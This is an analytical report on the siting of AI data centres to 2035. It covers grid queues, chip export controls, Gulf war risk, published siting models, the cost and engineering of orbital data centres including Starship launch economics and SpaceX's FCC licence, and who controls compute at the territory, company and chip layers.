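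Qu and colleagues assume that a signal takes 0.01 milliseconds per kilometre for the return trip through fibre, that cables run 1.2 times the direct distance, and that processing takes 5 milliseconds. Under the 100-millisecond limit, a data centre could therefore be up to (100 − 5) ÷ (0.01 × 1.2), or about 7,900 kilometres, from its users. A data centre in Canada could serve London, and one in the Gulf could serve most of Europe. With a limit of 50 milliseconds, the distance drops to 3,750 kilometres, roughly from Virginia to California.

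Training fits easily within these limits, because no user is waiting and the whole cluster can go wherever there is power. Inference matters more for total energy use, as it can account for up to 90% of the energy a model uses over its lifetime, according to Huang and colleagues. Much of it also tolerates delay. Someone who has given an AI agent an hour's work won't notice another tenth of a second. Network delay therefore rules out few places for most AI work, though laws on where data may go can be much stricter.

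### Chips and subsidies

Chip supply limits how much compute anyone can install, and the American government uses export controls to restrict where many of the chips may go. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

A country that can't buy American chips has few alternatives. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. For the separate-blocs scenario to come true, either China's chip industry must do far better than Epoch AI expects, or buyers outside the American camp must accept much less compute. Epoch AI also estimates that a disruption to the semiconductor supply chain would hit China 2.7 times as hard as the United States.

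Subsidies matter less than governments tend to hope. Phillips-Robins and colleagues explain that chips and other computing equipment make up most of the capital cost and are priced about the same everywhere, so a subsidy has to be large to change the overall cost much. They would rather governments offered faster approval in exchange for commitments such as using clean power or investing in the grid.

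Tax breaks can still decide between two places with similar waits, such as neighbouring states, because losing a typical American state's incentives costs a developer about 60% as much as a year's delay. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, found from company and policy documents that Microsoft and Oracle expand mainly where regulation and taxes favour them, whereas Google and Meta look for renewable power and good network connections.

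### War

The Gulf states can offer developers energy, money and quick approval, but the American and Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026 showed how vulnerable they are. In the Carnegie model, the UAE drops from first place to fourth if fighting delays its projects by a year and a half. Epoch AI judged in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, the Gulf's export route for oil and gas, probably wouldn't derail the worldwide build-out but could slow it and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. Gulf investors also finance projects elsewhere, so that disruption would reach beyond the region.

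Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may attract more attention from adversaries who want to harm their rivals. If value rises in proportion to size, a 1 GW site would be worth around $100 billion over its life, by the Carnegie figures, all of it in one fixed location. Ten 100 MW sites would spread the risk of attack but would suit inference better than a large training run.

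War risk is hard to include in a cost model because it may have no effect for years and then suddenly outweigh everything else. Assuming a higher interest rate for dangerous countries captures some of the risk, but treats it as a steady expense. A ministry relying on compute abroad would also want to know what happens if it loses all of that compute in one week.

### How much compute there will be to place

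The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that electricity use by all data centres will rise from 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, and that use by AI-focused sites will triple. The 2030 total is an average draw of about 108 gigawatts. Capacity has to be higher, because sites rarely run at full load.

The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* sets out three cases besides its central projection. In Lift-Off, people and companies adopt AI faster and the industry meets fewer obstacles. In High Efficiency, the same services need less electricity. In Headwinds, adoption is slow and local constraints are stronger.

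The IEA's central projection for data centre electricity use in 2030 hardly changed between its 2025 and 2026 reports, rising from 945 to 950 TWh. The only significant revision was to scale back the Lift-Off case in the near term, because developers can't build that fast, according to *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter by a reviewer of the 2025 report. Money was not the obstacle, since capital spending by five large technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025 and was due to rise by another 75% in 2026, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The agency still sees room for faster growth later, in the period the five scenarios cover, so the narrower near-term range is a poor guide to 2035.

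### Three models of siting

Three groups of researchers have modelled where data centres might be built, at different scales. Each group tried several cases, so a planner can check which results stay the same when the assumptions change. It is also worth checking whether the method allowed those results to change.

Chen and colleagues studied six American firms: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Oracle and Apple. They collected company reports, policy documents and news coverage from 2015 to 2025, then had a language model estimate where each firm would expand by 2030. Places that the documents mentioned positively scored higher. They converted the results into electricity use, assuming growth rates for new AI sites of 15%, 25% and 35% a year.

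More than 90% of the projected capacity was in North America, Western Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. The six firms' electricity use was projected to rise from about 118 TWh in 2024 to between 239 and 295 TWh in 2030, with fewer than ten states and countries accounting for nearly two-thirds of this use. The ratio of data-centre demand to a region's generating capacity, used to measure strain on the grid, was close to 0.5 in Ireland but below 0.1 in Texas, Japan and Australia. Japan's low ratio is encouraging for its plan.

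The concentration held in all three cases, but their design made this almost inevitable. The cases vary how fast firms build and how efficient their sites are but keep the estimated locations fixed, and the researchers placed older demand wherever each firm already had data centres. The load on individual places did vary, by as much as 30%. The choice of firms also matters, since it leaves out Chinese and Gulf owners as well as SpaceX, which has the largest AI data centre in the world. The 90% figure is a reasonable summary of what six companies had told the public by 2025, but it is weak evidence about 2035.

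Qu and colleagues looked for the cheapest arrangement of data centres rather than the one firms seem to intend. They estimated construction costs in more than 4,000 regions and combined them with maps of power lines, gas pipelines and fibre cables across 149 countries. They then used an optimisation program to place the data centres needed by 2030 at the lowest total cost, with a penalty for any capacity left without power. They ran it for all 36 combinations of the four IEA demand cases and nine climate policies.

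If countries expand their energy systems around existing hubs, 10–15% of the world's data-centre capacity is still waiting for a connection in 2030. When the program can move sites to places with spare power, more than 95% of the delayed capacity comes online. Moving sites also avoids 34–67 GW of new transmission capacity and cuts construction costs by 44–47% compared with generating power on site at the hubs. In the Headwinds case, the cost falls from $17.70 to $9.60 per watt, which saves about $800 million on a 100 MW site. These figures exclude the chips, which cost far more than the building.

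In every case, nearly 90% of the relocated capacity came from hubs in the United States and Europe, and the percentage saved by moving it was similar across cases. The destinations varied more. Canada took 46.7% of relocated capacity in Headwinds but only 29.3% in Lift-Off, as the best sites filled up. In Europe, the Nordic countries took most of the overflow when demand was low, but when demand was high, much of the remainder went to the Middle East. The amount of delayed capacity also varied greatly with climate policy, particularly in India, South Africa and Japan, because more wind and solar power puts more strain on transmission lines.

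Qu and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out energy security and data security. This especially weakens their high-demand result, in which the program assigns European work to the Gulf because power and network connections there are good. The program does not directly account for the risk of a missile strike or a law against moving the data. Their work shows how much room there is to build elsewhere, but a planner would have to judge how much of it companies and governments would accept.

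*Stochastic Long-Term Joint Decarbonization Planning for Power Systems and Data Centers* (Shao, Yu and Wong, 2025) models the area served by the grid operator PJM, which stretches from New Jersey to Illinois and hosts about a third of American data centres. It divides the area into 21 zones and assumes that one public planner chooses sites for data centres and power stations together, year by year to 2040, to keep both cost and carbon emissions low. It tests five paths for AI demand: high growth, a baseline, steady gains in efficiency, surges as new models appear, and a bust in which investment in data centres falls to zero after 2029.

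The Dominion zone, largely in Virginia, had the most capacity in all five cases. Its capacity reached 32.5 GW in the high-demand case and 25.3 GW in the baseline, compared with 2 to 5 GW at the time of the study. The zone has plentiful energy, strong links to neighbouring grids and a hub of undersea cables. Capacity in the smaller hubs was less predictable. ComEd, around Chicago, got 5.9 GW under high demand but 7.4 GW in the baseline, even though total capacity was lower in the baseline. The results also depended on the carbon price. More than 40 GW went to zones with dirtier power when the price was cut by a fifth, compared with about 28 GW when it was raised by a fifth.

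Dominion's lead therefore holds whether demand for AI is high or low, but the model doesn't account for opposition from residents, and Perry's bill would interrupt that lead in every case. The model also treats each zone as a single point, which hides congestion within the zone, a large part of the problem in Northern Virginia.

Shao and colleagues found Virginia the best place to build, while Qu and colleagues found that nearly half the relocated capacity leaves the United States. These results can be reconciled because the two models have different constraints. Shao's model keeps data centres within the PJM region and gives the planner until 2040 to build whatever lines they need. Qu's lets them go almost anywhere in the world but requires them to be running by 2030. Bringing power to the existing hubs makes sense if there is enough time and consent to do so; otherwise, it makes sense to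 move. In either case it is safe enough to assume that sites follow power, but a ministry in Tokyo or Ottawa can't tell from that whether the sites are coming.

### What could change by 2036

The wait for power in the United States could shorten within ten years. Transmission lines take four to eight years to permit and build, so if developers started in 2027, the lines would open between 2031 and 2035, during the period the scenarios cover. If officials put off decisions on these lines until 2030, the wait would probably stay long for most of that period. The wait could also lengthen faster than it shortens, since a legislature can pass a moratorium in one session.

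Subsidies, tariffs and export rules can change with a new government, and war can close off a region in days. Lenders' confidence takes longer to return, because those financing a twelve-year project will remember the last conflict. Chip supply also changes slowly, since a new source of advanced chips would need factories, packaging plants and memory. Huawei's projected output suggests that even a determined government may not manage this by 2030, though 2036 is harder to rule out. The speed of signals in fibre won't change over this period, nor will the cold climates and plentiful hydropower of Canada and Norway.

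The location of AI chips is less fixed than the current figures suggest. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the chips sold in the latest two years will always make up about 84% of all those ever sold. If only 40% of new compute went to the United States for two years, its share of the total would then fall from 72% to about 45%. With sales growth of 20% a year, it would fall only to 62%. A boom therefore gives other countries their best chance to overtake the United States, provided they already have the power connections to run the chips, while a slump would tend to preserve the American lead.

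## Under what conditions would much new compute go into orbit?

Whether many developers turn to orbit by 2035 to avoid the grid queue depends mainly on how cheaply SpaceX can fly its new rocket, Starship, and companies can mass-produce the satellites, and on how long the wait for power on Earth becomes. Physics rules out very little, but cost estimates range from a fifth less than a site on the ground to eight times as much. Much of that range comes from a handful of assumptions that a planner can check.

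### Sunlight and heat

Most designs use a dawn-dusk orbit, which follows the line between day and night and keeps a satellite in almost constant sunlight. Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers 1,361 watts per square metre, and Parrack and Moorhouse assume that panels would receive it 95% of the time. A good solar farm on Earth averages about 30% of its rated output, which manufacturers measure at 1,000 watts per square metre. A panel in orbit would therefore yield a little over four times as much energy as the same panel on Earth. In other low orbits, satellites spend about a third of their time in the Earth's shadow. Elbert and colleagues estimate that AI work there would need five to ten times the battery capacity that today's space-grade cells provide.

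The fairest comparison is with a developer on Earth who has to generate power on site. Parrack and Moorhouse estimate that supplying one kilowatt around the clock from solar panels, twelve hours of batteries and a backup gas turbine costs about $5,590. For one kilowatt in orbit, panels like those on SpaceX's Starlink communications satellites would cost $1,198 and weigh 17.56 kilograms, including spare area to make up for the roughly 8% of output they lose each year. The threshold is $250 per kilogram because launching the panels at that price adds $4,390, which brings the orbital total to almost exactly $5,590.

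A shortage of gas turbines on Earth would help the case for orbit more than lighter solar panels would. A developer who can't get a turbine needs enough batteries to last through days of bad weather, which raises the cost to $20,307. Solar power in orbit would then match that cost at (20,307 − 1,198) ÷ 17.56, or nearly $1,100 per kilogram. Lighter panels would raise the threshold only to about $570.

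Getting rid of heat is the objection people raise most often. In a vacuum there is no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite can only radiate it. The power that a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature:

P = εσT⁴ per square metre

Here ε measures how well the surface radiates, σ is a physical constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. A white panel at 20°C radiates about 770 watts per square metre from its two sides and absorbs 137 watts from the Sun and the Earth, leaving a net 633. At 40°C it sheds a net 866 watts, over a third more, though its absolute temperature is only 7% higher. Operators can't run the panel much hotter without extra equipment, because modern chips automatically slow down at about 85°C and the coolant has to be well below that.

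In a Brookings commentary, *Orbital data centers’ feasibility gap is a governance risk*, Tokos (2026) doubts that cooling is feasible at scale and cites a calculation that one orbital data centre would need 2.15 million square feet (about 200,000 square metres) of radiators. At 633 watts per square metre, they would shed roughly 126 megawatts, enough to cool a typical AI data centre. Parrack and Moorhouse allow 3.6 kilograms per square metre for carbon-fibre panels and their plumbing, so the whole array would weigh about 720 tonnes, or five Starship loads. The radiators would be large, but they aren't an obstacle in principle.

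Nobody has flown radiators this light at close to this scale, though. Those on the International Space Station, designed in the 1990s, shed about 13 watts per kilogram, while Parrack and Moorhouse assume 175 to 360. Elbert and colleagues put the radiator for a 100-kilowatt satellite at 400 square metres, compared with about 158 on Parrack and Moorhouse's figures. But they expect lighter radiators to cut the area by up to 30% and better cooling loops to cut it by another 40%. If those savings compound, the area could fall to 168 square metres. The two groups therefore nearly agree on how small the radiator could be but differ on how soon it will be ready, with Elbert and colleagues allowing five to ten years.

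### Failures, radiation and links

When a chip fails in a data centre on Earth, a technician replaces it. Meta had 419 hardware failures in 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 chips, about one every three hours, and kept training. In orbit a failed chip isn't replaced, so its share of the solar panels and radiators is wasted too. Parrack and Moorhouse assume that 9% of chips fail each year, so after five years 0.91⁵, or 62%, would still work. They therefore add 38% to the cost of everything except the chips, since an operator on Earth would also have to buy replacement chips. This may be slightly too high, because the average loss over the five years is nearer 20%. But the failure rate in orbit could be well above 9%, and a fault elsewhere in a satellite could disable every chip on board.

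The evidence on radiation is more reassuring, at least at low altitude. Google tested its own AI chip in a proton beam for Project Suncatcher, its plan to put such chips on satellites. Parrack and Moorhouse report that the memory first showed irregularities after a dose of 2,000 rads, and that nothing failed permanently up to 15,000. A shielded chip at 550 kilometres would receive about 750 rads in five years. Radiation also flips hundreds of bits a day in each chip's memory, but standard error correction fixes nearly all of them.

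The radiation dose rises steeply with altitude, to between 1,000 and 2,000 rads a year at 800 kilometres. Memory there could start to malfunction within a year or two. More shielding would help and is cheap compared with the chips, but moving satellites higher to avoid crowding would still expose them to more radiation.

Links between satellites limit the kind of work that orbital chips can do. Commercial laser links now carry about 1 to 100 gigabits per second over thousands of kilometres, far too little to connect the chips in a large training run. Google proposes flying satellites in tight clusters, a kilometre or less apart, which might raise this to 1,000 or 2,000 gigabits per second for each pair of transceivers. Starcloud, an American start-up, wants to dock modules of about 40 megawatts to a central spine and connect them with cables. Google would have to hold a dense formation without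 collisions, and Starcloud would need a kind of assembly in space that nobody has attempted. Google's case is stronger on radiation, where it has tested real chips, than on clusters, which are still a proposal.

Inference avoids this problem, so most analysts expect it to move into orbit first. NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from a national-security institute at the University of Virginia, expects training and other batch work to go first because they can tolerate slow links to the ground. Training can tolerate them, but its bottleneck is the traffic between chips. The delay to the ground is also small, since a signal from low orbit arrives in a few milliseconds. Training in orbit would make sense for a model small enough to fit on one satellite, or if Starcloud's design worked.

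Parrack and Moorhouse judge that data would be harder to steal in orbit than on Earth, since no staff work there, but that the satellites would be easier to destroy. Shooting them down one at a time would cost an attacker more than replacing them would cost their owner. An attacker with few satellites of its own could do more damage by filling an orbit with debris.

### What a Starship launch would cost

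Starship has a booster, which lifts the rocket off the pad, and an upper stage, which carries the cargo to orbit. SpaceX intends to catch both at the launch tower and fly them again. Parrack and Moorhouse estimate that building one of each costs $90 million, including $60 million for the booster. To get the cost per kilogram, they spread the building cost over the number of flights, add the cost of operations and divide by the payload.

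Suppose both parts fly ten times. Each flight then uses up $6 million of the booster's value and $3 million of the upper stage's. Operations add $5 million, for a total of $14 million, or about $93 per kilogram when spread over 150 tonnes.

| Flights per booster | Flights per upper stage | Cost per flight | Payload | Cost per kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $95 million | 200 tonnes | $475 |
| 10 | 1 | $41 million | 180 tonnes | $228 |
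| 10 | 10 | $14 million | 150 tonnes | $93 |
| 25 | 25 | $7.6 million | 150 tonnes | $51 |
| 100 | 100 | $2.9 million | 150 tonnes | $19 |

Reusing the booster alone would bring the cost below $250, but getting to $100 means reusing the upper stage as well, which is harder because it has to survive re-entry from orbit. The first few reuses save the most. If an upper stage flew five times instead of ten, the cost would be $113 instead of $93. Repairs could matter more than the number of flights, since an extra $10 million of work on the heat shield after each flight would raise the cost from $93 to $160.

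These figures are SpaceX's costs. Until a rival has a comparable rocket, SpaceX could charge customers far more.

### A gigawatt for five years

Cheap power is not enough to make orbital compute competitive if the rest of the satellite is expensive. Parrack and Moorhouse therefore estimate the full cost of running 1 GW of compute for five years, with the same $25.6 billion of computing hardware in every case. They spread the cost of buildings and power equipment on Earth over 20 years, but assume that everything in orbit is replaced after five.

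| Option | Total, $ billion | Excluding computing hardware, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, on the grid | 37.6 | 12.0 |
| Earth, own solar and gas | 36.8 | 11.2 |
| Earth, own solar and batteries | 42.5 | 16.9 |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kg | 48.2 | 22.6 |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kg | 35.0 | 9.4 |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kg | 30.3 | 4.7 |

Orbit costs $10.6 billion more than the grid when launch costs $250 per kilogram, and $2.6 billion less when launch costs $100 per kilogram. But the $100 case also assumes equipment 17% lighter than on Earth, and the $50 case 54% lighter, so a planner shouldn't attribute the whole saving to cheaper launches.

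At a launch price of $100 per kilogram, going into orbit would save a developer only 7%. In the Carnegie model of a 100 MW American data centre, opening a year late cost $543 million, or about $5.4 billion per gigawatt. That is twice the saving from orbit at $100 per kilogram, and about half the extra cost of orbit at $250. A developer facing a five-year queue could therefore rationally choose orbit before it was cheaper. But the developer could also generate power on site for $36.8 billion or build in Finland. Much new compute would go into orbit at $250 only if those alternatives were also slow or blocked, for example by turbine shortages or local opposition.

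In the separate-blocs scenario, the launch price is $250, so governments and companies would pay a premium for compute in orbit and would need a reason other than cost, such as security. In the orbital build-out scenario, the launch price is $100 or less, and operators could justify orbital compute on cost alone.

### Why the estimates disagree

Other analysts are less optimistic than Parrack and Moorhouse. Elbert and colleagues at the consultancy BCG find that, over 20 years, compute in orbit would now cost 2.5 to 3 times as much as on Earth. They expect that to fall to about 1.5 times over the next decade. Bain & Company, another consultancy, estimates that orbit costs roughly 50% more per kilowatt today but could become cheaper than Earth by the mid-2030s. Using Andrew McCalip's public cost model, which excludes chips, NSDPI estimates a five-year cost per gigawatt of $135.6 billion in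 orbit and $16.6 billion on Earth.

| Source | Less favourable estimate (orbit ÷ Earth) | More favourable estimate (orbit ÷ Earth) |
|---|---|---|
| NSDPI | about 8, excluding chips | 0.9, excluding chips, at $30 per kg with far better satellites |
| Elbert and colleagues | 2.5 to 3 today | 1.1, with a fully reusable Starship and few failures |
| Bain & Company | about 1.5 today | below 1 by the mid-2030s, at $50 to $100 per kg |
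| Parrack and Moorhouse | 1.3 at $250 per kg | 0.8 at $50 per kg |

Much of the gap comes from the launch price. NSDPI assumes $1,600 per kilogram, which it calls the expected figure for a fully reusable Starship, but that is close to what customers pay now and 17 times Parrack and Moorhouse's $93. Elbert and colleagues write that launch costs should fall to perhaps $100, but the case behind their ratio of 1.5 assumes a drop of only 67%, to about $500. When they assume that Starship meets its targets and satellites are also larger, the ratio drops to between 1.1 and 1.2. At similar launch prices, then, the two groups are perhaps 20 to 30 percentage points apart, much less than their conclusions suggest.

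Bain starts from $600 per kilogram for Falcon 9, SpaceX's current main rocket, while the others start from about $1,500. Bain may be counting what a launch costs SpaceX rather than what customers pay, which would partly explain why its estimate for today is so much lower than BCG's.

Satellite weight explains less of the disagreement between analysts than one might expect. Elbert and colleagues put the launch bill for 1 GW at $30 billion at today's price, which implies 20,000 tonnes. Bain's estimate of 1,000 Falcon 9 launches, at 23 tonnes each, implies 23,000. Parrack and Moorhouse's slow case for Starship implies about 41,000 tonnes per gigawatt, and NSDPI's figures imply about 48,000. The most hopeful analysts thus assume some of the heaviest satellites. An extra 20,000 tonnes adds $30 billion to the launch bill at $1,500 per kilogram but only $2 billion at $100, so weight will matter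 much less if launches become cheap.

The cost of the satellites is harder to resolve. Even if launches cost almost nothing, NSDPI's estimate for orbit would still be $58.9 billion, three and a half times the cost on Earth. It assumes $22 per watt for satellite hardware, based on a current Starlink model. Parrack and Moorhouse estimate just $9.40 per watt, including launch at $100 per kilogram but excluding the computing hardware. They assume that companies will learn to mass-produce AI satellites with cheap commercial solar cells, at a cost nobody has yet achieved. But NSDPI assumes that satellites are in sunlight only 60% of the time, which seems too low for a dawn-dusk orbit.

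By BCG's estimates, compute in orbit would cost about twice as much as on Earth today even if launches were free. BCG puts the total over 20 years at $660 million to $750 million per megawatt in orbit, about a fifth of it for launch, and $230 million to $300 million on Earth. Chips account for roughly half the orbital total, and that half alone exceeds the full cost of a site on Earth, chips included. BCG must therefore be assuming that operators in orbit buy more chips, or more expensive ones, for the same useful compute. Parrack and Moorhouse assume no such difference between orbit and Earth.

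Failures are probably a large part of the reason. Elbert and colleagues assume that a fault may force an operator to retire a whole satellite. In their ten-year case, computing in orbit costs 1.8 times as much as on Earth if 30% of satellites fail, and 1.5 times if 10% do. Only experience in orbit can settle which failure rate is right. A planner would learn more from a few years of data from even a small fleet than from another cost model.

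### How much could operators launch by 2035?

Parrack and Moorhouse offer a slow and a fast case. In the slow one, Starship suffers many setbacks and SpaceX can't reuse it quickly until mid-2030. By 2031 the company has 18 Starships, each needing six days between flights. That allows 18 × 365 ÷ 6 = 1,095 launches that year, which carry about 4 GW of compute.

They call this negligible next to the 100 GW or so that developers might build on the ground by 2030, but it is a substantial share of one year's additions. If developers were still adding a little over 20 GW a year on Earth, 4 GW in orbit would be about a sixth of all the capacity that entered service in 2031. At three times that pace on Earth, it would be about 6%.

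Starship still succeeds in the slow case, so the outcome could be worse. Regulators would also have to allow the flights. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American launches, has approved sites for 145 Starship launches a year, enough for about 0.5 GW. The slow case requires more than seven times as many. Parrack and Moorhouse think the limit will probably rise, since the present administration favours commercial space, but thousands of launches a year could provoke opposition, as data centres have in Virginia.

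The fast case is best used as an upper bound. In it, SpaceX masters rapid reuse by 2027 and has at least 48 Starships by early 2028. It then makes more than 10,000 launches in a year, about 28 a day, and operators have up to 100 GW running in orbit by the end of 2030. At $25.6 billion per gigawatt, the computing hardware alone for 100 GW would cost about $2.6 trillion. Spread over three years, that is more per year than the five largest technology companies were due to spend on everything in 2026. Parrack and Moorhouse expect chip production to become the limit before rockets do.

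Operators may find customers even if computing in orbit never becomes cheaper than on the ground. Elbert and colleagues expect orbit to take 10–15% of the AI data centre market by 2040 despite the higher cost. The work they think could move there includes jobs that can wait, such as generating videos or reviewing contracts in bulk, processing satellite images, and government work on data that must not cross a foreign network. Jobs that can wait are by far the largest group, at 40–45% of the market by 2030. But these customers have the least reason to pay extra, since a data centre in Canada or Norway could do the work equally well. Reaching 10–15% therefore seems to depend on the extra cost becoming small or the ground becoming very congested.

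### Starship's progress and the FCC licence

On November 13, 2026, Starship reached orbit on its 15th test flight, but the booster malfunctioned and ended up in the water (PBS News, *SpaceX’s Starship soars into orbit after booster malfunction thwarts double catch attempt*, 2026). The next day, SpaceX caught the upper stage on its return from orbit (Jewett, *SpaceX Catches Starship In Landing After Orbital Flight for First Time*, 2026). SpaceX had already caught several boosters and reflown one.

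The catch shows that an upper stage can survive re-entry and return to the tower. That makes the $93 calculation more believable, because it depends most on the upper stage, which nobody had recovered before November. SpaceX still has to fly the same upper stage twice, then ten times, and the catch doesn't show how much work the heat shield needs between flights. The loss of the booster shows that even the more familiar half of the system isn't yet reliable. The fast case requires SpaceX to go from a first catch to rapid reuse in about a year.

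On 25 November the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, gave SpaceX conditional permission for up to one million orbital data centre satellites. The company calls the system Starmind. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* sets out the deadlines:

| Deadline | Satellites in operation |
|---|---|
| November 2033 | 1 |
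| November 2035 | 100,000 |
| November 2038 | 500,000 |
| November 2040 | 1,000,000 |

These are the latest dates the licence allows, not FCC forecasts of what SpaceX will do. The company could launch its first satellite years before 2033 or abandon the project. In Parrack and Moorhouse's slow case, operators have several gigawatts in orbit two years before the first deadline. The later deadlines would be very hard to meet. To go from one satellite to 100,000 in two years, SpaceX would have to launch 50,000 a year, about 20 times the number of Starlink satellites it launched in 2025.

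The table also leaves out power, which matters more than the number of satellites. If each satellite ran 100 kilowatts of chips, 100,000 of them would provide 10 GW, the amount in the Manifold question about 2035. With the 27 kilowatts that NSDPI assumes, they would provide 2.7 GW. The satellites will be 70 to 75 metres long, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026), so 100 kilowatts per satellite is at least conceivable.

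The licence removes one legal obstacle but leaves the cost and engineering questions open. CircleID reports that it allows SpaceX to use radio only for backup and emergency control, so the satellites will have to send nearly all their data by laser. Because clouds interfere with lasers, SpaceX would need many ground stations in different climates or a relay through other satellites.

The FCC has also put off a decision on SpaceX's request to dispose of certain old satellites by means other than burning them up in the atmosphere. Parrack and Moorhouse estimate that 100 GW in orbit would release 30 to 70 times as much aluminium oxide on re-entry as current plans for large constellations, with uncertain effects on the ozone layer. Moving old satellites into a higher "graveyard" orbit would avoid these emissions but use more fuel. If 1% of a million satellites failed before disposal, they would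 become 10,000 pieces of uncontrolled debris.

SpaceX's own claims are more ambitious than any of the independent estimates. According to an FCC notice (2026), the company's application called the system a "first step" towards a civilisation that can use the Sun's full power. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) bases the case on abundant solar energy and radiative cooling. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has claimed that space will be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years. Parrack and Moorhouse allow three to five years because SpaceX tends to set ambitious timetables.

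Critics of the plan should take SpaceX's record seriously. The company has flown a single Falcon booster more than 30 times and builds thousands of satellites a year, so it has already done, on a smaller scale, much of what the plan requires. It also has a financial interest in being optimistic. Tokos points out that orbital data centres featured prominently when SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, and worries that an untested idea can support a high valuation. But the same interest might lead SpaceX to build early and at a loss, to secure the market before rivals have a comparable rocket, so some compute could reach orbit before the cost estimates justify it.

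### Other operators

Several American companies plan to put compute in orbit. Google announced its Suncatcher project in November 2025, and Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram test satellite with one Nvidia H100 chip the same year. Neither has its own rocket. Blue Origin has New Glenn, but it carries 45 tonnes, less than a third of Starship's load, and the company shelved its work on a reusable upper stage. Parrack and Moorhouse estimate that SpaceX's closest competitors are three to five years behind.

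China has gone furthest in running AI in orbit. Its Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 working satellites, which have run Alibaba's Qwen3 model. State media reported plans for a much larger "Space Cloud" by 2030, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up*. NSDPI describes the work as part of Chinese military strategy and notes that China is building ground stations across Africa and South America to support its satellites.

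Twelve satellites are still a demonstration, and China lacks a cheap way to launch thousands more. Parrack and Moorhouse expect its Long March 9 rocket, which should lift 150 tonnes, to first fly between 2030 and 2033. China also has less to gain from orbit than the United States, because it has enough power but too few advanced chips. Putting chips where nobody can repair them would make that shortage worse. A Chinese build-out before 2036 is more likely to serve the armed forces, or to process data from other satellites, than to replace ordinary data centres.

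### Earlier constellations

Companies have made large plans for low orbit before. Iridium, a satellite phone network that Motorola backed, cost about $5 billion and began service in November 1998 with 66 satellites. It went bankrupt nine months later. The satellites worked, but ordinary mobile networks had spread quickly while Iridium was being built, and few people would pay for a heavier, more expensive phone. New owners bought the system for about $25 million, and it is still operating.

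Teledesic, with money from Bill Gates and the telecoms investor Craig McCaw, planned to provide internet access from 840 satellites. The FCC licensed it in 1997. The company later cut the number to 288, launched a single test satellite and stopped work in 2002.

Teledesic had a licence for its satellite network but never completed it, so a licence is weak evidence that an orbital project will be built. Iridium's failure is a more useful warning for orbital compute because it resulted from improvements in mobile networks on the ground. Developers might similarly spend years preparing satellites to avoid the queue for American grid connections, only for new transmission lines or lower-than-expected demand to shorten that queue.

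Starlink is a counterexample. SpaceX originally sought 42,000 satellites and now has more than 11,000 in orbit, Newsweek reports, far more than any earlier operator. It launched them on its own reusable rockets, which neither Iridium nor Teledesic had. Three cases are too few to give a success rate, but they are a reason to treat the number in an application as a ceiling. Starlink has reached about a quarter of its original number. A quarter of Starmind would be 250,000 satellites, or 25 GW at 100 kilowatts each, more than Japan plans to add on the ground by 2035.

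## Who would control compute in each place?

If SpaceX put 25 GW of Starmind into orbit, it alone would run the system, and only the US government would have jurisdiction over it, wherever the customers lived. Control over a data centre on the ground is often more divided. The host government can refuse a permit or cut off the power, while another government can give orders to the operator or decide whether it can buy new chips.

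### Territory, company and chips

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) divides "compute sovereignty" into three layers: how much AI compute a country has on its territory, the nationality of the data centres' owners, and the nationality of the chip suppliers. It examines nine public cloud providers from the United States, China and Europe, which together have about 70% of the world market.

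The nine had 225 cloud regions, or clusters of large, connected data centres, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. AI chips were available in 132 of these regions, across 33 countries. Only 24 of the countries had chips suitable for training, and the other nine could just run finished models. Figures from ITPro and from The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* give very different pictures of territory and ownership:

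| | United States | China | Europe | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI cloud regions on its territory | 26 | 22 | 27 (EU only) | 57 |
| AI cloud regions run by its companies | 87 | 39 | 6 | not surveyed |

European companies run only six of these regions worldwide, so non-European companies must run at least 21 of the 27 in the EU. Chip supply is even more concentrated. American companies supply over 95% of AI chips, and only the United States and China have their own suppliers, according to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, which draws on the same research.

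These counts give a small region the same weight as a huge one, which is partly why the United States has a fifth of the regions but 72% of the compute by Epoch AI's estimate. They also exclude sites that AI companies build for themselves, such as Colossus 2.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) weights projects by investment, which better reflects their size. It covers 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion in total, using public information up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total value. Among projects with a reported AI use, their share of the value was 56%. Operators from the host country had 11% of the total value and Chinese companies had 5%, though the Chinese figure is probably too low because China publishes little. The researchers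 could not identify an operator for another 36%. If those projects resemble the rest, American companies operate about three-quarters of the total value.

The Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, one of the projects that CNAS tracks, is Emirati at the territory layer, mixed at the company layer, and American at the chip layer. Its roughly 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips are in the United Arab Emirates, and the government aims to keep sensitive data inside the emirate. The Emirati firm G42 provides the underlying infrastructure, and the American firm Oracle runs the cloud service. The UAE can decide who enters the building and whether it has power, but it needs Oracle's cooperation to run the service and the US government's permission to replace the chips.

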